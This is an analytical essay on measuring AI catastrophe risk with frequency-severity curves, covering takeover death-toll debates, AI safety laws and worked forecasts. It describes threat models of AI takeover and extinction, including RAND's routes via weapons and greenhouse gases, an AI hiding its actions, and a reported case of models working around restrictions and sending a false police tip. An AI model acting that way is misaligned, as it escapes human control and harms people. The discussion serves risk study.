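Levin first argues that people would resist. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would attack, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also doubts that an AI that cared enough about people to take over without bloodshed would care too little to avoid killing billions by accident. This is a good objection to partial disasters in which industry kills half of humanity without the rest resisting.

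But defeated people often surrender. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. That was about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants.

Surrender saves lives only if the winner accepts it. Some of Greenblatt's critics pointed out that an AI, unlike the leaders of a human coup, might not want people to rule over. Greenblatt replied that killing could still be a poor strategy. Early on, mass murder would provoke a stronger response, and later, when the AI had overwhelming power, more deaths would hardly improve its chances. The most dangerous period would then be when the AI could win, but not easily.

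A bloodless takeover doesn't guarantee a low final toll. The Observatory argues that an AI in control could cause extinction however and whenever it liked. The final toll therefore depends on the AI's goals, and the amount of fighting during the takeover is little evidence of what those are.

### Defences that fail together

Levin also argues that complex societies absorb damage until their defences fail, after which losses rise sharply. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. Similarly, an army protects civilians from a genocidal enemy until the army is defeated.

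Both examples are realistic, but neither usually ends with everyone dead. A tenfold increase from 10 million deaths is only 100 million, which is inside the supposed gap.

Whether a collapse would go further depends on how closely defences are linked. Suppose the world has ten regions of 800 million people, and each region's defences have a 50% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten hold or all ten fail is only 2 in 1,024, so some regions' defences would almost certainly fail while others held. If one failure always brings down the rest, all ten hold or all ten fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that failures could become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same AI models and infrastructure. Levin's argument therefore gets stronger as more countries depend on the same few systems.

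### Is killing half of humanity a narrow target?

Levin's third argument is an analogy with plane crashes. He writes that most airliner accidents kill nobody, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share, such as 35% or 50%. Few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half the passengers. Similarly, he thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

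Levin gives no source for these proportions, so they are best treated as an illustration. They also depend on what counts as a fatal accident. A flight on which turbulence killed one passenger would qualify, and counting many such flights would enlarge the low cluster.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while humanity is spread over several continents. A disaster that kills everyone in one city may leave another untouched. A change in the atmosphere would be more like a plane crash, because it would reach everybody.

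Levin adds that a superintelligence might be able to kill far more people than exist. The same reasoning gave asteroids a point mass at world population. A rough calculation shows how much it supports here. Suppose the number of people an AI would kill, if the supply were unlimited, could be anything from 1,000 to a quadrillion (10^15), with every power of ten equally likely. Then the chances are

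- 41% that fewer than 80 million die
- 17% that between 80 million and 7.92 billion die
- 42% that everyone dies, or nearly everyone

The point mass is large, but 28% of the disasters with at least 80 million deaths still fall in the middle, close to the 22% implied by Levin's own figures. A death toll of exactly half the population is unlikely, but the middle runs from 1% to 99%, which covers two powers of ten.

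His last argument is that a rogue AI might be irrational. He writes that when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory or malicious persona, and that such an AI might not consider how little it would give up by keeping humans alive. This is a fair criticism of Greenblatt's reliance on small motives. It supports the two-cluster claim less well, because an irrational AI might also abandon an attack halfway or carry it out badly.

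### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI that tried to exterminate humanity could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team then tried to disprove this by examining how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change to cause extinction.

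Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but the AI would still have to kill the communities that isolated themselves.

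Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

On an F-N plot, a nuclear war that kills a few billion people is in the middle, the pathogen that kills 99.99% of people is almost at the right-hand end, and the gases are at the end. Scattered survivors, like the remote communities that tournament participants mentioned, lower the point mass at extinction but don't make near-total death tolls unlikely.

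According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, and the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing. It would also need to keep going after society collapsed, because survivors would remain. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of these four were missing. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

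The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND thought of. One commenter asked for a concrete alternative. Greenblatt's industrial expansion is one, and it doesn't require the AI to want to kill anyone, so RAND's finding that extinction requires intent holds only for the routes it studied.

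### A process that dies out or saturates

Levin's picture of early defeat or total collapse resembles a standard result about epidemics. Suppose one infected person arrives in a large population where nobody is immune, and each case infects R others on average. If the first few cases happen to infect nobody, the outbreak dies out. Otherwise it grows until it runs short of people to infect.

If a large outbreak infects a share z of the population, each person receives an average of Rz infectious contacts and escapes them all with probability e^(−Rz). The share infected therefore satisfies

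z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

When infections occur independently at random, the chance that one case starts a large outbreak is also z.

| R | Chance of dying out early | Share infected otherwise | Number who escape, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 18% | 6.6 billion |
| 1.5 | 42% | 58% | 3.3 billion |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 56 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 360,000 |

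At R = 2, a fifth of outbreaks die out early, and fewer than 1 in 50,000 infect 20 or more people before dying out. Nearly all the rest infect about 6.4 billion people. A plot of how often outbreaks reach each size would fall over the first few cases, stay flat for eight powers of ten, and then drop.

A takeover attempt could follow the same pattern. Each computer, bank account or human helper that an AI gained might help it gain more. R would be the average number of others that each one helped the AI gain before people cut off its access. If R is below 1, the attempt dies out, and if R is well above 1, the AI either fails early or takes nearly everything.

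This provides a mechanism for the two-outcome view, but z measures how far control spreads, not how many people die. If a disease infects 80% of people and kills 1% of those infected, the upper cluster of death tolls is at 0.8% of the population. An AI could likewise take control of everything and kill few people or none.

Saturation also leaves survivors. For fewer than one of 8 billion people to survive, R would have to be about 23. So the upper cluster from a process of this kind tends to fall below world population, and killing everyone would require something more, such as a deliberate search for survivors or a poisoned atmosphere.

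The gap is clear only when R is the same every time. As R rises from just above 1 to 2, the share of the population infected in a large outbreak rises from almost nothing to 80%. Each historical disease had outbreaks that died out and others that spread, yet Corral's smooth log-normal curve fitted the death tolls of past epidemics. Diseases differ in how fast they spread and how often they kill, and people change their behaviour when they see an epidemic coming. AI systems and the responses to them would also vary.

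How much outcomes varied might depend on when an AI tried to take over. An AI that waited until it was far stronger than its opponents would have a high R, so the outcome would be close to all or nothing. An AI that saw a risk of being shut down or overtaken by a rival might act as soon as it had any chance of success. Its R would then be near 1, where intermediate outcomes are most likely.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive extreme outcomes from a different kind of threshold. Some property of an AI system, α, varies at random. It might be the computing power used in training. Below a critical value α_c the damage, Y, is zero, and above it the system jumps to a harmful state. Perrier's theorem states that, for large y,

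P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where the margin η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. If this were right, the chance of damage above y would level off at the chance of crossing the threshold. That would be a plateau, and capping the damage at world population would turn it into a point mass.

The proof doesn't hold up. In Perrier's main example, damage rises smoothly from zero as α moves past the threshold. Greater damage then needs a greater distance, so η(y) grows with y instead of shrinking. Elsewhere the proof assumes that damage becomes infinite as α comes down to the threshold. Damage would then exceed y only when α was *within* η(y) of the threshold, and the chance of that falls to zero as y increases. Both versions give a lump of probability at zero damage and a thinning tail with no plateau, a pattern that would describe damage from a chemical plant equally well.

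### What could fill the gap

In an online discussion before he wrote his notes, Greenblatt gave a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die. He guessed, with little confidence, that the toll in the scenarios he had in mind might follow a log-normal distribution centred on about a billion, which puts many outcomes in the middle of the range. Another participant found this suspicious. They could imagine an industrial accident that killed millions, or an AI that killed almost 8 billion and scanned the rest, but a toll of about a billion seemed too specific an outcome to expect.

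Greenblatt answered with examples. An AI might release a bioweapon to destabilise the world and improve its own position. It might control some countries and kill part of their population to secure its hold. Rival AIs that would each prefer to keep humans alive might do extreme environmental damage while racing one another. A world war might also break out. The Second World War killed a share of humanity equal to about 300 million people today, so a billion deaths would be roughly three times that toll.

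He didn't say how widely the death tolls would spread around a billion. If one standard deviation is a factor of three, about two thirds of them fall between 330 million and 3 billion, and about 3% exceed 8 billion. Capping the tolls above 8 billion at world population gives a small point mass at the right-hand end of the plot, even though this guess is the least favourable to the two-outcome view.

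War is the most convincing of his examples, because it doesn't require an AI to have a finely balanced attitude to people. Greenblatt later guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, or under 2 billion people. RAND also expected survivors. Several rival AIs would make war more likely, and each would have reason to strike first.

Failed takeovers could also fill the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which harm begins, spreads, overcomes attempts to intervene, and then prevents survival and recovery. Each step needs its own evidence, and because the chain can stop at several points, the resulting disasters would vary in size.

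Writers on loss of control have described many disasters short of extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The other eight include two engineered pandemics, a large war, two failures of vital infrastructure and a cyberattack. The estimated damage across all 12 runs from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

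The eight scenarios can't go on a plot of deaths as they stand, because Stix and colleagues measured severity in dollars, and a cyberattack can cost billions without killing many people. Counting published scenarios also doesn't show how likely they are, and extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. But the list does show that people have thought of scenarios that belong in the middle of the plot, so a lack of ideas can't explain an empty middle.

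Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated deaths from an AI takeover separately from other deaths linked to AI. He put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%, which implies a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. He gave a further 9% chance that most people die in other ways, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, as a result of powerful AI or in the upheaval soon after it. An estimate that assumes a takeover leaves out these other causes, which include many of the events most likely to have intermediate death tolls.

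The curve also depends on how an analyst counts events. Suppose a failed takeover kills 300 million people and a later takeover kills everyone else. An F-N curve should show two events, one at 300 million and one at the number of people then alive. Greenblatt adds up everyone who dies along the way, so his method would record one extinction and no event at 300 million.

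## How AI laws and safety frameworks set severity thresholds

Lawmakers have had to decide how bad an AI disaster must be before special rules apply, without agreement on how many people one would kill. California set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same wording. This threshold is near the low end of the severity axis, and the laws don't distinguish further between a disaster that just exceeds it and one that kills everyone.

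### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

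- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish how they assess and reduce these risks. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days.

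The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has the same definition but allows only 72 hours for a report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 set a higher threshold of more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Earlier drafts of the New York bill also set a higher threshold, at 100 or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

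Britain's original limit for industrial accidents also started at 50 people, but HSE paired it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. The American laws set no frequency, and their phrase "foreseeable and material" has no numerical meaning. A developer whose model poses a catastrophic risk doesn't break the law by admitting it. The developer's main duties are to disclose the risk, report incidents and follow its own published plan. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

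A low threshold works well for disclosure. An event that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people, so a company can't leave extinction out of its assessment by arguing that the law concerns smaller accidents. Using the same threshold to measure whether a technology has become safer causes problems.

### One height on the curve

If we ignore injuries and property damage, the legal threshold of "more than 50 deaths" corresponds to the height of the F-N curve at 51 deaths, F(51), which is almost the same as F(50). In the worked example of a technology with a point mass, limited-harm events follow F(N) = 0.01/N up to 100,000 deaths, and extinction has a probability of 0.00001 per year. The table shows how two safety measures would change the yearly frequency of events above the legal threshold and the expected deaths from those events.

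| Safety measure | F(51) per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000206 | 80,000 |
| Prevent half of all limited-harm events | 0.000108 | 80,000 |
| Prevent extinction | 0.000196 | 0.09 |

The first measure nearly halves F(51) but saves only about one life every 20 years, while the second removes almost all of the expected deaths but lowers F(51) by only 5%. A regulator who tracked only the number of events above the threshold would wrongly prefer the first.

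Lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 nearly doubles the frequency of qualifying events in the example, but every event it adds kills between 51 and 100 people, so the change doesn't help.

SB 53 lets companies use "multiple-tiered thresholds" in their published plans, so a developer could add one threshold at 800 million deaths and another at the world population, which would mean extinction. The ratio of the curve's heights at these two points would show whether it falls or stays flat between them, as it does for forecasts of catastrophe and extinction. The law doesn't require either threshold.

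### The European Union's Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with acceptable risk more directly. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter. That chapter concerns the most advanced models on the EU market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the Code must always assess: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

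The Code defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This can happen without any deaths or injuries, so the definition includes events at N = 0.

Under Commitment 4, which the same website reproduces, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to develop, sell or use a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says companies must set these criteria in advance. If the risk is too high, they reduce it and assess it again.

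The Code also calls for estimates of both severity and probability but sets no values for either, whereas California sets a severity but no probability. One of the Code's examples pairs the placeholders "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the formats the Code permits, including a risk score, a matrix and a probability distribution. A company could comply by drawing an F-N curve with a criterion line, or by calling a risk "moderate", which cannot be plotted on either axis.

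The acceptance criteria must include a safety margin for errors in the assessment, changes in the model and safeguards that fail. For extinction, the margin might have to be very large. Dickens's and Grilo's estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of at least 60,000. If a company set its limit at one in a million and wanted a margin that wide, its estimate would have to be below about one in 60 billion. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out the margin.

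### From limits on risk to limits on capability

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk estimates. These thresholds are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. For instance, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs stronger security. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they show only that harm is possible. The likelihood of harm also depends on who has access to the model and how well society is prepared.

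Koessler and colleagues proposed using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company first sets a limit on risk, then builds a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to a harm. Finally, it finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back within it.

Suppose the limit on the probability of extinction is 1 in a million per year. A company estimates that a model with a certain level of hacking skill has a 1% chance per year of attempting a takeover, and that an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per year, ten times the limit. The company must then make its safeguards ten times more effective or set the capability threshold below that level of skill. These figures are invented, but any real calculation would need similar estimates.

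Koessler and colleagues mention F-N diagrams only briefly, as one way to display a risk threshold, and give no AI example. But they discuss three choices that affect where a limit on extinction would go.

According to one study, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. The yearly frequency they accept for 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Extending these limits to 8 billion deaths with a slope of −1 gives 1.25 × 10^(−13) and 1.25 × 10^(−18) per year. An AI regulator who copied an existing limit could therefore end up with either figure.

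The limit also depends on which scenarios it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Officials replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Extinction also needs a single limit, because a company that allowed one in a million for each of the Code's four risks would allow a total of four in a million at world population.

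The third choice is the period over which to measure risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business year, but note that developing a biological weapon could take longer. A takeover might also come years after the decision that made it possible. Unlike a limit on deaths in the coming year, a limit on the risk created by each release would include those later years.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman and others, 2025) calls for safety margins and suggests thresholds for deception, discrimination and economic harm, among others. Most of these thresholds can't be plotted on an axis of deaths.

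None of these laws and proposals gives a numerical limit for extinction itself. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability that a highly advanced AI escapes human control. He called this the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, who is credited with the limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb. Companies would still need a limit to compare their estimates with.

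### The case against numbers

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents and that researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. They add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control has no relevant historical record.

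Koessler and colleagues hope that records of near misses and small-scale harm will improve the estimates. This should work for cyberattacks, which range from minor to severe, but less well for a risk that fits the two-outcome view.

Their other main objection is that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a company underestimates how often small accidents happen, its accident record will soon show the error. But if it puts the yearly chance of extinction at one in a billion when the true figure is one in 1,000, there is still about a 90% chance that a century will pass without exposing the error.

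One remedy is to divide the estimate among several assessors, so that no one person controls the result. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps someone come up with the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the pathogen. This protects against one biased assessor, but less well against a bias they all share. If the result is the product of five estimates and each is half what it should be, the result is 32 times too low.

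These are good reasons not to let a number alone decide whether a company releases a model, but weaker reasons for having no number. Companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, and a limit set in advance makes it harder to call the risk acceptable afterwards. The limit could also serve as a trigger, as Lewis suggested for criterion lines. Exceeding it could then lead to outside testing or a regulator's decision instead of a ban.

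### Adding up risks and choosing a baseline

Even if companies had reliable risk estimates, they would have no settled way to combine them. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers generally judge each risk separately, without explicitly stating the total. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

Traditional risk management sometimes accepts a new risk if an equal or greater reduction has been made elsewhere, a principle called "globally at least equivalent". If risk is measured in expected deaths, a company could offset a one in 100,000 yearly chance of extinction by saving 80,000 lives a year with new medicines. Rejecting this trade because it could end humanity requires a separate limit on extinction risk that no benefit elsewhere can offset.

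Whether a risk crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. Many companies estimate "marginal risk", the amount a model adds to an existing level. Some compare a new model with their own previous one, and others with a competitor's. If ten releases in a row each add a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction, every increase looks small, but the plateau rises to one in 100,000. Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but they class rogue AI as a new risk. Its natural baseline is zero, so the whole plateau counts as added risk.

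In aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for the whole industry. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that similar consistency would make AI companies' decisions easier for outsiders to understand.

### Three degrees of lost control

A loss of control can be measured by more than the number of deaths. Stix and colleagues, of the research organisation Apollo Research, define its severity as how many people are affected and how badly, and its persistence as how hard the harm is to interrupt. Interrupting the harm means stopping both the AI and any process it has started, but doesn't require reversing the damage already done.

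| Degree | Description | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | from about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, notably human extinction | about $550 trillion |

Stix and colleagues took the lower boundary from the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. They adjusted that figure for inflation. The upper boundary is only illustrative because they found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe.

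To place scenarios on the scale, they kept those that explained how the harm would happen, fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control, and had enough detail for an estimate of the cost. For half of the 12 that remained, they found published estimates for similar events. For the others, they made rough calculations of their own. They then converted dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log(dollars) / log(550 trillion)

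Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, and extinction scores 100. California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage would score 61, just inside the "deviation" category.

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both of the plot's axes, severity and persistence, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line. They argue that longer disasters usually cost more, which is reasonable for blackouts and recessions. But the second axis adds no information, and the plot can't distinguish an expensive disaster that ends in a day from a cheaper one that nobody can stop.

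Measuring severity in dollars also makes extinction look closer to ordinary disasters. A total of $550 trillion for extinction is about $69,000 for each of 8 billion people, while California's two thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, work out to $20 million per person.

All 12 scenarios were above the lower boundary, and Stix and colleagues inferred that today's incidents shouldn't count as loss of control. The evidence for this is weak because people who write about future disasters naturally choose large ones. An AI coding system recently deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. The EU's definition, read literally, covers this incident, but Stix and colleagues class it as a deviation. They accept that such events could be early warnings of something worse.

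### Losing control without losing lives

Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. Yet they describe their upper boundary as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense, which is what disempowerment means. Disempowerment therefore belongs beside extinction on a plot that uses their description of severity, but it might not appear at all on a plot of economic damage, since an economy run by AI could grow quickly while people had no say in it.

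MacAskill expects humanity to survive most cases of disempowerment, but those cases could still kill anywhere from nobody to nearly everyone. Cases with no deaths are at N = 0, so they don't appear on an F-N plot.

Minor incidents are missing from the plot for the same reason. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

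| Event | Deaths | Can people regain control? | Effect on the F-N curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | 0 | Yes | None |
| Permanent takeover without violence | 0 | No | None |
| War started by an AI that people later shut down | 2 billion | Yes | Raises it up to 2 billion deaths |
| Takeover that kills everyone | 8 billion | No | Raises it up to W |

The first two events have the same position on the deaths axis, although one took up a little police time and the other would permanently affect all of humanity. Measuring only deaths can also make a partial improvement look complete. Suppose a safeguard ensured that an AI that took over would kill no one, but didn't make a takeover less likely. The plateau would vanish from the plot. In the worked example, this would save 80,000 expected lives a year, which is a huge gain, but people would be just as likely to lose control of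 their future.

A second curve could show loss of control, which the first one leaves out. Its horizontal axis would be the time for which people can't stop or redirect an AI system, and its height at t would be the yearly frequency of episodes lasting t or longer. The incidents Anthropic reported would be near the left-hand end. Permanent disempowerment and extinction by an uncontrollable AI would form a plateau that continues however far the axis runs. Someone who cares about both deaths and control would need both curves.

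Short episodes are already happening, so evidence can also accumulate at the left-hand end of the second curve. Only some of it will be reported under California's SB 53. In AGORA's copy of the law, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate rule covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it would not cover the false tip, which went to the police.

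## An AI risk curve worked through, from estimates to plot

Drawing a frequency-severity curve for deaths from AI requires yearly rates for at least two death tolls, which can be derived from the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for 2100. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity and a 0.38% chance of it causing extinction, while AI experts gave 12% and 3%. These forecasts are four years old, but the same steps work for any newer pair.

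### From a probability by 2100 to a yearly rate

The tournament closed in October 2022, so these forecasts cover about 78 years. If events arrive at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one in T years is P = 1 − e^(−rT), which gives

r = −ln(1 − P) / T

The superforecasters' 0.38% converts to 0.00381/78, or about 4.9 × 10^(−5) per year (1 in 20,000). The experts' 3% converts to about 3.9 × 10^(−4) per year (1 in 2,600).

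Dividing P by 78 would have given almost the same answers, but this shortcut gives too low a rate when P is large. Experts in the 2026 survey put the chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050 at 62%. Dividing that by 24 years gives 0.026 events a year, while the formula gives 0.040.

A constant rate is doubtful for AI, judging by the tournament's answers. Participants gave estimates for 2030 and 2050 as well as 2100, so the formula can be applied to each period separately.

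| Period | Superforecasters, extinctions per year | AI experts, extinctions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 1.25 × 10^(−7) | 2.5 × 10^(−5) |
| 2030–2050 | 1.5 × 10^(−5) | 5.4 × 10^(−4) |
| 2050–2100 | 7.0 × 10^(−5) | 3.9 × 10^(−4) |
| Constant rate for 2022–2100 | 4.9 × 10^(−5) | 3.9 × 10^(−4) |

The superforecasters' rate rises more than 500-fold between the first period and the last. Their constant rate is 390 times too high for the 2020s and about 30% too low for the years after 2050. The experts' rate peaks between 2030 and 2050, then falls by more than a quarter. (These rates come from group medians, so no single forecaster need have held them.)

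Hadshar also reports a follow-up survey in which participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that changes the world as much as that would. Under this assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The higher figures are the better starting point for someone who now thinks AGI before 2070 is nearly certain, and they would put the superforecasters' constant rate at 1.3 × 10^(−4).

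The same survey included a question about extinction by 2200. The experts' median rose by only one percentage point, to 7%, which implies that the yearly rate after 2100 is about a seventh of the average before it. They seem to have had in mind a dangerous period, with much lower risk afterward if humanity survives it. The superforecasters' median tripled to 3%, so their implied yearly rate is higher after 2100. The question didn't specify a cause, so part of each percentage may reflect nuclear war or a pandemic.

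The constant rates are still usable if the plot has the label "average year, 2022 to 2100".

### Placing the points

| Deaths, N | Superforecasters, F(N) per year | AI experts, F(N) per year |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 2.8 × 10^(−4) | 1.6 × 10^(−3) |
| 8 billion (W) | 4.9 × 10^(−5) | 3.9 × 10^(−4) |

Extinction contributes a plateau at the height in the bottom row. Strictly, the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors puts the drop at 7,999,995,000 deaths.

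Because F(N) is cumulative, the other point raises the plateau in the superforecasters' curve to at least 2.8 × 10^(−4) from 1 death to 800 million. The curve may be far higher there, because the tournament's two questions left out smaller AI disasters. A dashed line marked "at least" would show that this value is a lower bound.

Between 800 million and 8 billion deaths, the curve could take any path that never rises. The usual straight line on logarithmic axes is a guess about events that the tournament's questions didn't cover. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed just over 800 million people, the curve would drop at once and then run flat to W. If they all left only a few million survivors, it would stay at 2.8 × 10^(−4) almost to W.

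### Comparing the curve with the British line

The superforecasters' extinction plateau crosses HSE's line, 0.01/N, at about 200 deaths, and the experts' plateau crosses it at about 26. Neither crossing is evidence about accidents of those sizes.

The table gives the ratio of curve to line, which Evans and Høj use to score a hazard by its worst point.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
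| Ratio at 800 million deaths | 22 million | 130 million |
| Ratio at W | 39 million | 310 million |

The score is at least the number in the bottom row. For the superforecasters, it could be as high as 220 million if the catastrophes short of extinction killed nearly everyone, because the curve would then still be at 2.8 × 10^(−4) just before W.

HSE meant its line for a single site, while the forecasts cover all the AI in the world. Scaled up to every such site on Earth, the limit is about 1 in 5 million per year. The superforecasters' constant rate is still about 230 times that limit, and the experts' is about 1,900 times.

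The choice of period can change this result. At the superforecasters' rate for 2022 to 2030, the risk of extinction was 100,000 times the limit for one site but only about 60% of the scaled limit, so a company that wanted to pass could quote that rate. At the same forecasters' rate for 2050 to 2100, the risk would be more than 300 times the scaled limit.

### What the deaths axis hides

A logarithmic axis from 1 death to 8 billion covers 9.9 powers of ten, and the range from the death of a tenth of humanity to extinction takes up only one of them. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, that range is about 100 pixels, and the outcomes that matter most for humanity's future lie within the last pixel.

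The alternative is to plot survivors on the horizontal axis, which runs from 8 billion on the left to 1 on the right. The height at S is then the yearly frequency of events that leave S or fewer people alive. This changes the points' horizontal positions but not their heights.

| Outcome | Pixels from the right-hand edge, deaths axis | Pixels from the right-hand edge, survivors axis |
|---|---|---|
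| 10% die | 101 | 995 |
| 50% die | 30 | 970 |
| 90% die | 5 | 899 |
| 99% die | 0.4 | 798 |
| 5,000 people survive | 0.00003 | 374 |
| One person survives | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody survives | 0 | no position |

The superforecasters' two points are 101 pixels apart on the deaths axis and more than 600 apart on the survivors axis. The wider gap leaves room to plot RAND's pathogen that leaves 800,000 people alive, and the two million people in the Sahara.

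The last row needs special treatment because zero has no logarithm. An analyst can leave a gap after the right-hand edge and add a column marked "0". The added column makes clear, as the deaths axis does not, that the tournament has no figure for zero survivors. The tournament's "extinction" includes outcomes with up to 4,999 survivors, so the probability that nobody survives could be anything from zero to the full 4.9 × 10^(−5).

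A survivors axis is useless for ordinary accidents because they all crowd against the left-hand edge. A linear axis of deaths has a similar fault. The range from 10% dead to extinction would take up nine tenths of the width, but on a plot 1,000 pixels wide, every accident that killed fewer than 8 million people would fall in the first pixel.

### Four ways to show the mass

**A labelled drop at W** is the plain F-N curve, extended to world population, with p written beside the drop. The number is necessary because the drop's length depends on where the analyst ends the vertical axis, so a longer drop need not mean a bigger risk. If the axis stops at 10^(−9), the superforecasters' drop covers 4.7 powers of ten. If it stops at 10^(−12), low enough to show the British limit at W, the drop covers 7.7.

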